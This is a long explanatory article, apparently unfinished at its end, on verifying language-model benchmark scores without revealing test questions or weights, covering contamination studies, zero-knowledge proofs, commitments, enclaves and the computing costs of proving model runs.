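# Verifying AI test results without revealing the test: zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

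## Why can a secret test not simply be run on a secret model?

Developers of large language models compare and advertise their systems using scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for grading the answers. A score is informative only if the questions are new to the model, so the evaluator, who owns the test, often keeps them secret. The developer, who owns the model, also keeps its weights secret. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy could use them to run the model. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's secret. Researchers have proposed doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, a joint computation under encryption, or a run inside sealed hardware. All three take more work than an ordinary test, and the case for them depends on what each side gives up in an ordinary test.

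### The two usual arrangements

The evaluator usually sends its questions through the developer's API, the interface that customers' programs also use. This keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers, but the questions arrive there in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. The evaluator must then trust the developer not to keep them.

Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator a copy of the weights to run on its own machines. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can just download the weights, since the developer has already published them. If the model is proprietary and the evaluator's security is worse than the developer's, sharing the weights puts a very large investment at risk and perhaps exposes dangerous capabilities to theft. Some evaluators get weights for work that requires them, such as probing a model's internal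 activations, but they tend to have close ties to the developer and are often its own employees. Trask and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator that has received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in order to protect a benchmark.

ARC Prize, which runs competitions on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, keeps 120 "semi-private" tasks that it sends to commercial APIs and another 120 fully private tasks that it sends to nobody. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says the semi-private tasks "carry some risk of leakage" and the fully private ones are, in theory, free from it. But the ARC Prize rules for 2025 required solutions to run on the private tasks without internet access, which excluded every system that works through an API, including GPT and Claude.

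### What contamination does to a score

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. It may be deliberate or accidental. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the accidental routes: web crawlers pick up the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, and the question-and-answer collections used for later training contain similar items. Restricting access to a benchmark helps but does not fully prevent contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), questions can still enter training data indirectly, through merged data collections or through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

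Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the problem from outside in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*. They had a language model reword two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and compared how well 31 models predicted the original and reworded text. If a model predicts the original much better, it has probably memorised the wording. They concluded that about half of the models may have trained on the benchmarks' *training* portions, which exist for that purpose but give an advantage over models that never used them. Their evidence on the test portions was weaker. The clearest case was a small model, Qwen-1.8B, which correctly completed every five-token fragment the researchers sampled from 25 problems in the MATH test. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the models,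 which is accurate only if "benchmark" includes the training portions.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much a leaked test raises a score. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies the score jumped to the ceiling. Scores fell back to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, which showed that the models had memorized the test rather than learned mathematics.

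The same experiment shows that a leak can affect a model well before it affects the score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the models' loss on the test, that is, how badly they predict the reference solutions, and fitted it with the curve

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the computation spent on training and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer spent. Clean training data gave an E of 3.594, and 316 copies of the test brought it down to 0.0347. With only one copy, almost every model already had a lower loss than the clean E. It would be rash to carry the thresholds over to commercial systems. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, and further training on fresh text diluted the effect. On the other hand, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

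The most direct evidence for current models comes from Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave four public base models (models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers and in one case a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 80.1% of the GSM8K test. The researchers then recomputed the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four. Two of the others, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The recomputed average is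 deliberately harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

Qin and colleagues also looked at Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks that hides its grading rules from the model while it works. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, although its instructions did not contain them. Its predecessor did so on one task. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

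These studies all concern tests whose files are online, and none caught a developer training on questions that an evaluator had sent through an API. Xu and colleagues mention this only as a risk. Such a leak would be hard to catch, though. Their comparison can miss a model that has trained on both portions of a benchmark or on reformatted questions. One model, Aquila2-34B, had accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test, and the fragment check did poorly at exposing it, apparently because the answers were laid out differently in the training copy. Evaluators therefore have good reason to prevent leaks, since they cannot rely on finding them afterwards.

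A developer can also benefit from seeing test questions even if its model memorises none of them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Developers collect the questions sent to their models, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on such data can raise scores, but doesn't establish that either company did so. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

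### What promises achieve

Evaluators who use an API usually protect themselves with a zero data retention or "no logging" clause, in which the developer agrees not to store the questions. ARC Prize requires this of every provider it tests. The clause gives the evaluator a legal claim, and if the developer keeps to it, there is no stored copy that could leak by accident. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, which announces Google's pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such safeguards have long kept outside test questions confidential. They may be right, but Google is one of the companies making the promise, and evaluators cannot check whether it is kept. The questions still pass in readable form through machines that the developer controls. A forgotten debugging log would break the agreement unintentionally, and quite possibly without anyone noticing.

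Some promises have been much less formal. OpenAI commissioned a set of difficult mathematics problems, FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and has access to them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set. In a statement on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said there was a "verbal agreement" that the material would not be used in training. The holdout set offered firmer protection because OpenAI would receive the questions for its 50 problems but not the solutions. This prevents a developer from training on the answer key, but the developer could still read the questions and work out its own answers.

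An outsider who reads a published score is in a worse position, because they are not a party to the contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who grant deeper access usually do so on individually negotiated terms that the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether its results are published. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside access has focused mainly on the developer's security and has often overlooked the evaluator's. It argues that if evaluators cannot keep their own work private, it is difficult to fully trust their independence or their results.

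### What an outsider may want confirmed, and what must stay hidden

Suppose that an evaluator has written a test of ten questions with an answer key, and that a developer's model gets seven of them right. The announcement "our model scored seven out of ten" then contains four separate claims:

1. This model, and not some stronger one, gave the answers.
2. It answered these ten questions, and not an easier set.
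3. The grading rules, correctly applied, give a score of seven.
4. The model that took the test is the model now in use.

A method can establish some of these claims and leave others open. The claim about current use is the easiest to forget, but a developer can replace the model the day after the test. Chatbot Arena shows that this concern is practical. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and they found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could access.

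A test may need to be kept secret from the developer, the cloud operator and the public. The developer might train on the ten questions. The cloud operator, which owns the computers the test runs on, can in principle read whatever an ordinary machine is processing. If the questions become public, web crawlers will collect them too, and some safety-test prompts, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, may be unfit to publish. Testing through the API keeps the questions from the public but reveals them to the developer. If the developer hands over the weights instead, the evaluator can keep the questions from the developer, but if the evaluator rents its computers, the cloud operator could read both the questions and the weights. One company can hold two of these roles, as Google did in its 2026 pilot, where it owned the model and ran the cloud.

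### The basic tools

A *hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file using a public formula. The evaluator computes the hash of the file containing the ten questions. Changing one comma in question four produces a different hash, and in practice no two different files have the same hash.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. If the evaluator publishes a hash of its test before the run, anyone who later receives the test can check that nobody has swapped a question. A plain hash is unsafe when the secret is easy to guess. Ten yes-or-no questions, for example, have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys, so a developer could hash them all and look for the match. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random number before hashing. The developer can commit to its model's weights in the same way.

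A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement might be that the model fixed by one cryptographic commitment scores seven points on the test fixed by another. The prover uses the secret data to make the proof, and the verifier, such as a regulator or journalist, checks it without seeing the data.

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the ten encrypted questions. The model answers them inside the enclave, and if the software is sound, only the score comes out.

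*Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software running in an enclave. The chip signs a hash of that software with a key the manufacturer vouches for. Before sending any questions, the evaluator compares this hash with the hash of the program both sides have agreed on. Without this check, the program inside the enclave might copy all ten questions to the developer.

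## From whom can a zero-knowledge proof hide the test questions?

The party that makes a zero-knowledge proof works directly from the secret data. If a developer proves that its model answered seven of an evaluator's ten secret questions correctly, a journalist who checks the proof learns none of the questions, but the developer has seen all ten. There are ways around this, but each has a drawback because of how cryptographers define a proof.

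### What a proof guarantees

A proof concerns a public *statement* and a private *witness*, which is the secret data that make the statement true. For a test score, the witness includes the model's weights. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, list three properties that proofs about machine-learning models typically need:

- *Completeness*: if the prover holds a valid witness and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts. A developer whose model really got seven questions right can prove it.
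- *Knowledge soundness*: if the verifier accepts, the prover holds a valid witness. A developer whose model got seven right cannot prove eight.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that a valid witness exists.

Soundness has to require that the prover knows a witness, not just that one exists. A hash is much shorter than most files, so countless possible files share any given hash, even though nobody can find two of them in practice. One of those files is very probably a test on which the model scores ten out of ten, so a proof that such a test exists would be almost worthless. Cryptographers define knowledge precisely with an *extractor*, a procedure that could recover a valid witness from any prover able to convince the verifier. The extractor exists only in the mathematics, and a real verifier cannot use it to steal the data.

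An outsider also needs a proof that they can check later, without having taken part in the test. In some systems, the prover and verifier exchange messages, and the proof convinces only that verifier. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a *non-interactive* proof, a short file that anyone can check, so that a third party can settle a dispute between a model's owner and its customer.

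Some of these systems depend on public parameters generated from random numbers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, warn that anyone who kept those numbers could defeat both the security and the privacy of the proofs. Their system uses parameters that many contributors generated together, a procedure that is safe as long as at least one contributor destroys their share of the random numbers.

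### The statement about a test score

Let W be the model's weights and D the test, made up of ten questions q₁, …, q₁₀ and their correct answers a₁, …, a₁₀. Write f(q; W) for the answer that a model with weights W gives to question q. The score is then

Score(W, D) = the number of questions i for which f(qᵢ; W) = aᵢ

The developer commits to its weights and the evaluator to its test. Each mixes in a random number, r_W or r_D:

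c_W = Commit(W; r_W)

c_D = Commit(D; r_D)

For a score s, the prover then proves this statement:

*The prover knows W, D, r_W and r_D such that Commit(W; r_W) = c_W, Commit(D; r_D) = c_D and Score(W, D) = s.*

The public parts are the two commitments, the score, and the program that runs the model and compares its answers with the key. The weights, the questions, the answer key and the two random numbers are secret. The program reveals a little about the model. South and colleagues note that their proofs implicitly reveal a model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer, the design behind most language models.

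All three conditions must hold for the same W and the same D. If a developer could prove them separately, it might commit to one model and let a stronger one answer the questions. Kang and colleagues therefore compute the hash inside the proof, together with the model's run. Their method can hash the weights, the inputs or both.

The proof also has to cover the grading. This is fairly easy for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single token (a word or part of a word). It is much harder for HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs and the grader runs them. South and colleagues point out that hiding the programs while proving the score would require verifying each token in the right order and then verifying that the finished code was run correctly. If another language model grades the answers, that model's run would presumably need a proof as well.

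The developer must also decide how much of the model's output to publish. The option that needs the least computation, according to South and colleagues, is to bundle the proofs for the individual questions and let the reader add up the score, but this exposes every answer. That could be a serious leak if the test is secret, since an answer often suggests the question. They therefore describe a further proof that checks the individual proofs and reveals only the total, but then outsiders can't look for patterns in the results. A facial recognition system may have high overall accuracy and still do much worse on some groups of people, and a proof of only the overall accuracy would conceal this.

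### Why the prover must know the questions

The prover claims to know the test D, among other things, and knowledge soundness guarantees that this claim is true. If a developer could prove its score without having the questions, the proof would lack knowledge soundness and would not be convincing. Faster computers would therefore not solve the problem. Zero knowledge does not help the evaluator either, because it limits what the *verifier* learns, while the evaluator, who wrote the test, wants to keep the questions from the prover.

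Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *pvCNN*, find the same division in earlier work on image-recognition models. Most systems protect either the model or the test data, depending on which of them serves as the prover's witness. A proof can hide both from the public, as Kang and colleagues show, but somebody still has to hold both in order to make it. Who sees what then depends on who that is:

| Who makes the proof | Who does not see the questions | Who does not see the weights |
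|---|---|---|
| Developer, on a public test | Nobody | Evaluator and public |
| Developer, on a secret test | Public | Evaluator and public |
| Evaluator, on a secret test | Developer and public | Public |
| Both, by joint computation | Developer and public | Evaluator and public |

Only joint computation gives a double-blind evaluation. The arrangement in the second row can still be useful if the developer sees the questions too late to exploit them.

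### Commit first, reveal later

Kang and colleagues describe a protocol for a customer who wants to check a model's accuracy before paying for it. The customer plays the evaluator's part. With a proof of the full statement above, the ten-question test would go as follows:

1. The developer publishes c_W, which fixes its model. The evaluator publishes c_D, which fixes its test.
2. The evaluator sends the developer the ten questions, the answer key and the random number r_D. The developer recomputes c_D to check that these are the questions the evaluator committed to.
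3. The developer runs the model, which gets seven questions right.
4. The developer makes the proof from W, D and the two random numbers, and publishes it with the score.
5. A journalist checks the proof against c_W, c_D and the number seven. The evaluator confirms that c_D belongs to its test.

By the time the developer reads question four, it is too late to train the model on that question for this test, because the new weights would not match c_W. The developer also cannot replace the question with an easier one, because the altered test would not match c_D. For the same reason, the evaluator cannot add harder questions after seeing which model it is testing.

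The order of the first two steps is essential because a developer that knows the test in advance can build a model to fit it. But the proof would look the same if the developer had read the questions before choosing its weights. An outsider therefore needs dated commitments, or the evaluator's word that the test stayed secret until the developer had committed to its weights. Luck and colleagues found that many published schemes either reveal the test first or do not state when they reveal it. In their own protocol, commit-sample-prove, the evaluator draws the questions at random only after receiving the developer's commitment, so there is no finished test that could leak before then.

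Between steps 3 and 4, the developer can also run the model privately on the questions, see a poor score and withdraw. Kang and colleagues try to deter this with deposits. As an invented example, suppose each question costs $100 to write, $10 to prove and $1 to run. For ten questions, both parties would place $2,000 in escrow, plus a fee. If the developer proves that its model reached the agreed accuracy, the customer pays it $200. If the model falls short, the developer forfeits its $2,000. But if the developer withdraws after receiving the questions, the customer loses $10 to cover the cost of running the model. The protocol also requires a much larger deposit for each model, which Kang and colleagues argue makes withdrawing in bad faith unprofitable. Even so, a developer that withdraws keeps the questions, and outsiders will see only the tests that went well unless someone also publishes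 the withdrawals.

Whether or not the developer finishes, it can train its next model on the ten questions, so a later score on them would mean little. Luck and colleagues conclude that secure testing is unlikely if evaluators reuse a test that the model's owner has largely learned, and they call for a continuous supply of new questions. The evaluator could perhaps still use the old questions on another company's model, but only if the first developer hadn't shared them.

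A serious test needs far more than ten questions, which makes this expensive. Luck and colleagues consider a test that a model passes if its error rate stays within a margin δ of an agreed limit. The chance that a model passes although its true error rate exceeds the limit by more than 2δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of questions, drawn at random from the kind of material the model is meant to handle. With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, the bound is below one in a thousand. With ten questions and the same margin it comes to about 1.98, which is no assurance at all, since no probability exceeds 1. Kang and colleagues accept a 5% risk of error and a margin of five points, and still need 600 questions. A margin of one point raises the number to 14,979.

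Committing first therefore suits tests that an evaluator can produce cheaply in large numbers, such as puzzles generated by a computer program or fresh records from a large database. It is much less suitable for a small set of problems written by experts, and it is a poor choice for weapons questions that the evaluator does not want to send to anyone.

The evaluator could at least keep the answer key secret. It would send the developer only the questions, and the developer would prove which answers its model gave. The evaluator would then prove that those answers earn seven points, with both proofs referring to the same commitments. Keeping the key secret would give about the same protection as the holdout set in FrontierMath.

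### Letting the evaluator make the proof

If the evaluator makes the proof, the questions never leave its computers. The evaluator must also have the model's weights, since they are part of the witness too, but this is no obstacle for an open-weight model. Kang and colleagues provide for this case of public weights and hidden inputs. Weng and colleagues describe an earlier system, ZEN, in which the test data are the witness and the prover and verifier share the model. With such a proof, anyone could confirm a published model's score on a test that only the test's author has read, and the author could reuse the test.

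For a proprietary model, the developer would have to hand over its weights, which is the disclosure it wanted to avoid. The two sides could instead give the weights and the test questions to a third party they both trust. But a party trustworthy enough to hold both could also run the test and announce the score itself. With a proof, the public would not have to trust the third party's honesty about the result, but the developer and the evaluator would still have to trust it to keep their secrets.

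In a joint computation, neither party gives its secret to anyone in readable form. Weng and colleagues' system, pvCNN, is an early example that also produces proofs. The tester encrypts its data so that others can compute on it without decrypting it. The developer runs the private first part of its model on the encrypted data, and an outside server runs the less sensitive remainder. The prover must still know its witness, but the developer now holds an encrypted copy of the test. The server receives the output of the first part unencrypted, so a malicious server could try to reconstruct the test data from it. Weng and colleagues rely on a special training method to make this harder.

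### What a score on an unknown test is worth

Even if the questions stay hidden from everyone who should not see them, a reader of the proof cannot tell what the score means. South and colleagues write that their method can already make a model's inputs and outputs private, but that the results are then "information-free in a vacuum". The journalist learns that some model got seven out of ten on some test, but does not know whether the test was hard.

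The problem is worst when the developer supplies the test. It could write ten arbitrary questions, use its own model's answers as the key, commit to this test and prove a score of ten out of ten. The proof would be valid, because it shows only that W and D match their commitments and produce the score, not that the answer key is correct.

South and colleagues suggest several ways to give such a score some meaning. If two models take a test with the same hash, a reader can compare their scores without seeing the questions. A developer could use this to show that its new model does better than its old one. A regulator or company could keep an unreleased test and run it on many models, so that its scores became a recognised standard. They also suggest proving facts about the test separately, in proofs that contain the same hash as the proof of the score.

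For the ten questions, such a fact might be that no two are identical or that none appears on a public list of older questions. A computer can check these facts by comparing text, but it cannot check that way whether a question is difficult or measures knowledge of chemistry. Somebody competent would have to read the test and sign its hash. The reader would then rely on that person's judgement about the questions and on the proof for the score.

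Kang and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a court orders a company to hand over all documents that a model classifies as relevant. The company can prove that it ran the model on every document it committed to, but it might have committed to fake documents. If the documents come from a trusted source, that source can sign their hashes. If not, the judge can let the other side inspect a random sample. An evaluator with a large test could likewise commit to each question separately, then reveal a few chosen at random by an outsider. The sample would give the outsider a fair idea of the rest, but the evaluator would have to retire the revealed questions.

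Most research avoids this difficulty by making the test public. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses 27 representative studies and describes the usual design for proving a test result. The questions, their correct answers, a commitment to the weights and the score the model has to reach are all public, and only the weights themselves are secret. South and colleagues' main system also works this way. Any reader can then judge from the questions what the score is worth, but anyone collecting training data can use the questions too. The design keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator, as testing through an API already does, and adds assurance that the developer did not invent the score. However, an evaluator with a secret test would have to reveal its questions to everyone.

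## What does it cost to prove a test run?

A developer needs far more computing power to prove a test result than to produce it. In 2024, proving a single token from a toy language model took 46 minutes. By late 2026, one graphics card could prove 4,096 tokens of text for a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in a minute and a half, although that proof did not fully hide the model. Checking a proof takes much less computing power and is usually done in seconds.

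### The steps from a model to a proof

South and colleagues built their system on ezkl, an open-source toolkit that some of them develop. To prove a score on the ten-question test, a developer would go through six steps:

1. *Export the model.* The developer saves the model in ONNX, a standard file format that describes a network as a series of operations.
2. *Round its numbers.* Models calculate with fractions, but proofs work with whole numbers. The developer therefore multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 128, for example, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 94. A finer scale preserves more of the model's accuracy but makes the proof more expensive.
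3. *Turn each operation into constraints.* A constraint is a small arithmetic equation that holds only if the model carried out that piece of the computation correctly.
4. *Create the keys.* From the constraints, the toolkit computes a large proving key and a small verification key. The developer does this once and can use the same keys for every question.
5. *Prove each answer.* The developer runs the model on the ten questions in the ordinary way and records the rounded inputs and outputs. It then makes a proof for each answer from this record, the secret weights and the proving key.
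6. *Combine the proofs.* The developer either publishes all ten proofs together or makes a further proof that reveals only the score. This extra step can add considerably to the cost.

Most of a network's work consists of dot products, in which the model multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. In ezkl, the constraints for a dot product follow a running total:

m₀ = 0

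mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ · yᵢ

For the inputs (2, 3, 1) and the weights (4, 1, 5), the running totals are 8, 11 and 16. Each multiplication produces one constraint, so this example produces three, and a list of a thousand entries produces a thousand.

Some operations that are trivial for an ordinary processor take several constraints. To prove that 9 is the largest number in a list, the prover must show that no entry is larger than 9 and that some entry equals 9.

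Rounding can change the model's outputs by a few percent. But the developer runs the rounded model before proving anything, so it can see whether the score has dropped and choose a finer scale if necessary.

### Why memory runs out first

South and colleagues measured what it takes to prove a test run on several small models. They used machines with ordinary processors, no graphics card (GPU), and about a terabyte of memory.

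| Model | Parameters | Constraints | Time per proof | Proving key | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 0.03 s |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 0.10 s |
| Decoder that generates pictures of faces | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 16 GB | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a miniature language model | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 2.69 s |

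Proving time depends on the number of operations, not directly on the number of parameters. The picture decoder has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but its proof took one-twentieth as long. A network can use the same weight many times in one run, and each use adds constraints.

South and colleagues describe proving time as growing roughly linearly with the number of constraints. In theory it rises in steps, because the system pads the number of constraints to the next power of two. The one exception to the linear trend in the table is nanoGPT, which took about 300 microseconds per constraint, compared with about 70 for both the LSTM and the decoder. Predictions of its proving time based on the smaller models would therefore have been too low.

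A developer cannot make a proof on a machine with too little memory for the proving key, however long it is willing to wait. South and colleagues found that the size of this key was the main limit on the models they could handle. Stored at four bytes per parameter, nanoGPT takes up one megabyte, and its key is about 219,000 times larger. *NanoZK* (2026) reports a similar limit in its tests of ezkl, which could not handle networks that represent each token with more than 512 numbers because preparing the constraints used up 64 GB of memory.

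Adding processors speeds up proving only up to a point if the whole model goes into one proof. *zkComposer* (2026) found that proving time stopped falling beyond 16 parallel threads. Both papers therefore split the model into pieces with separate proofs. The proofs must also show that each piece's output is the next piece's input.

### The bill for 1,000 questions

Suppose that a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and that nanoGPT answers each with a single token. At 2,781 seconds per proof, one machine would need

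1,000 × 2,781 s = 2,781,000 s, or about 32 days.

If each answer is 200 tokens long, the developer has to prove every token separately:

200,000 × 2,781 s = 556,200,000 s, or about 17.6 years.

South and colleagues point out that the developer can let the model write the whole answer first and then prove all its tokens in parallel. With 200 machines, the longer test would also take 32 days, but each machine would need enough memory for the 219 GB key. Checking the 200,000 proofs would take one verifier six days at 2.69 seconds each, and storing them would take 140 GB at 0.7 MB each. Neither figure includes a final proof that combines the results. NanoGPT is also far too small to do well on a serious test.

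### Proving later, or proving only a sample

South and colleagues suggest that developers "predict, then prove". An ordinary run of the model is quick and produces all the data the prover needs, so the developer can announce the model's score today and deliver the proof next month. This shortens the wait for the score but doesn't save any computation. Until the proof arrives, readers have to trust the developer, and a developer that has lied may never deliver it.

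When a customer requests such a proof for an earlier answer, it also shows slightly less than one made along with the answer. It shows that the company has a model with the committed weights that can produce the answer, but the company might have used a different model at the time.

Random spot checks do save computation. The developer commits to all 1,000 answers, and the evaluator then picks some of them at random for the developer to prove. The order matters, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could give honest answers to just those questions. If a fraction f of the answers is false and the evaluator picks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about

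1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 50 checks, nanoGPT's one-token test would take 1.6 days to prove instead of 32. If the developer had faked 100 of the 1,000 answers, the evaluator would have a 99.5% chance of catching it. The chance falls to about 40% with ten fakes and 5% with one. Spot checks can therefore expose a grossly inflated score, but a developer that adds one percentage point will probably go undetected. Raising the chance of catching ten fakes to 95% would take about 300 proofs, or nearly ten days.

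A verifier can also sample parts of the computation behind a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only those that the verifier samples. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking it took 12.4. When the same researchers ran zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, a proof took 388 seconds. Unlike a full proof, the sampling method misses errors outside the sample and requires the prover to show the verifier some of the model's weights and intermediate values.

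*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the sampled parts secret by checking them inside a zero-knowledge proof. The prover determines the sample from a hash of its own data, so nobody has to send it a challenge. A dishonest prover could keep changing its data slightly until it gets a convenient sample, so Song takes enough samples to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts. The default is 315 samples, but a prover can still get just under half of the computation wrong without any risk of rejection. It can also replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

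Song designed these limits to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. They work much less well for a test, because the grade may depend on the last few tokens of a long reply. A developer that wanted a better score could change only those tokens and stay well within the limits.

### How proofs for language models became faster

Several newer systems prove a model's whole answer at once instead of making a separate proof for every token. A language model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Once the answer is complete, a single pass over the whole text can compute the model's prediction for every token. The prover can prove this one pass and show that each token of the answer matches its prediction. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose cost depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how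 much of it the model wrote.

The other large savings come from the way provers handle sums, non-linear functions and memory.

#### Sum-check protocols

The *sum-check protocol* allows a verifier to check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose that the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that their sum is 17. It treats them as the values of a function at the four corners of a square:

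f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 2, f(1,1) = 7

The simplest formula that gives these values also defines f away from the corners:

f(x,y) = 3(1−x)(1−y) + 5(1−x)y + 2x(1−y) + 7xy

The check then has four steps:

1. The prover adds f(x,0) and f(x,1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. Since 8 + 4 = 12, f(4,0) and f(4,1) should add up to 12.
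3. The prover sends f(4,y) = 14y − 1. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets −1 and 13, and confirms that they add up to 12.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 2, which gives 14 · 2 − 1 = 27. The prover uses its commitment to show that f(4,2) really is 27.

If the true sum is 17 and the prover claims 18, it has to send a false formula in the first step. The graphs of the false and true formulas are two different straight lines, which meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly disagree at the verifier's random x. The prover then has to send another false formula, and in the last step the verifier uses the commitment to catch the error. Solberg draws the random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so a cheating prover has practically no chance of going undetected.

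Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs about 20 rounds. The matrix multiplications in a neural network are sums of this kind. With this method, the prover doesn't have to commit to every running total, which ezkl requires.

Peng and colleagues explain that sum-check methods suit neural networks because the networks compute in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the last layer's output and reduces it to a claim about that layer's input and weights. That input is the previous layer's output, so the prover can repeat the step for each earlier layer until it reaches the question.

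The verifier in the example learns something about the four numbers from the messages, for instance that the first two add up to 8. A zero-knowledge version has to mask the messages with random values, and not every fast system does this.

#### Lookup tables

Neural networks also use functions that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials. For these functions, the prover can use a public table that lists the correct output for every permitted input, and prove that each input-output pair in its computation appears in the table.

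A widely used method, LogUp, checks all the lookups together. Let a₁, a₂, … be the pairs that the prover used, each encoded as one number, and let t₁, t₂, … be the entries in the table. If the prover used entry tⱼ cⱼ times, then

Σᵢ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σⱼ cⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

The verifier tests this equation at a random value of X. If the prover used a pair that isn't in the table, the left side has a fraction that the right side lacks, and the two sides will almost certainly differ. Both sides are long sums, so the prover can use sum-check on them too. The ezkl toolkit already used LogUp, but large models need many lookups. Solberg counts 108 billion for a text of 4,096 tokens.

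The slowest of these functions to prove is often the softmax in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so softmax takes a larger share of the proving time for longer texts.

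#### Smaller numbers and graphics cards

Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. The zkLLM system uses a prime so large that no intermediate value reaches it. Solberg uses one just below 2³¹. Numbers of that size fit into a single machine word, so a processor can handle them much faster.

Two results that differ by exactly this prime look the same, so a dishonest prover could pass off a wrong result as correct. To prevent this, Solberg proves that the values in every constraint stay within limits that keep both sides of the equation below the prime.

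GPUs speed this up further because they do thousands of these calculations at once, but moving data between the GPU and the rest of the computer can still waste much of the time. After Solberg recorded the GPU's instructions for one layer and replayed them for the others, proof time fell from 133 to 106 seconds.

Solberg's prover also needs little memory. It works through the model layer by layer, holds only one layer's intermediate values at a time, and recomputes some values instead of storing them. For a model with 32.5 billion parameters, it used 37 GiB on the GPU and 101 GiB in the host computer. That total is smaller than the proving key for nanoGPT, a model with 1/130,000 as many parameters.

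### The results so far

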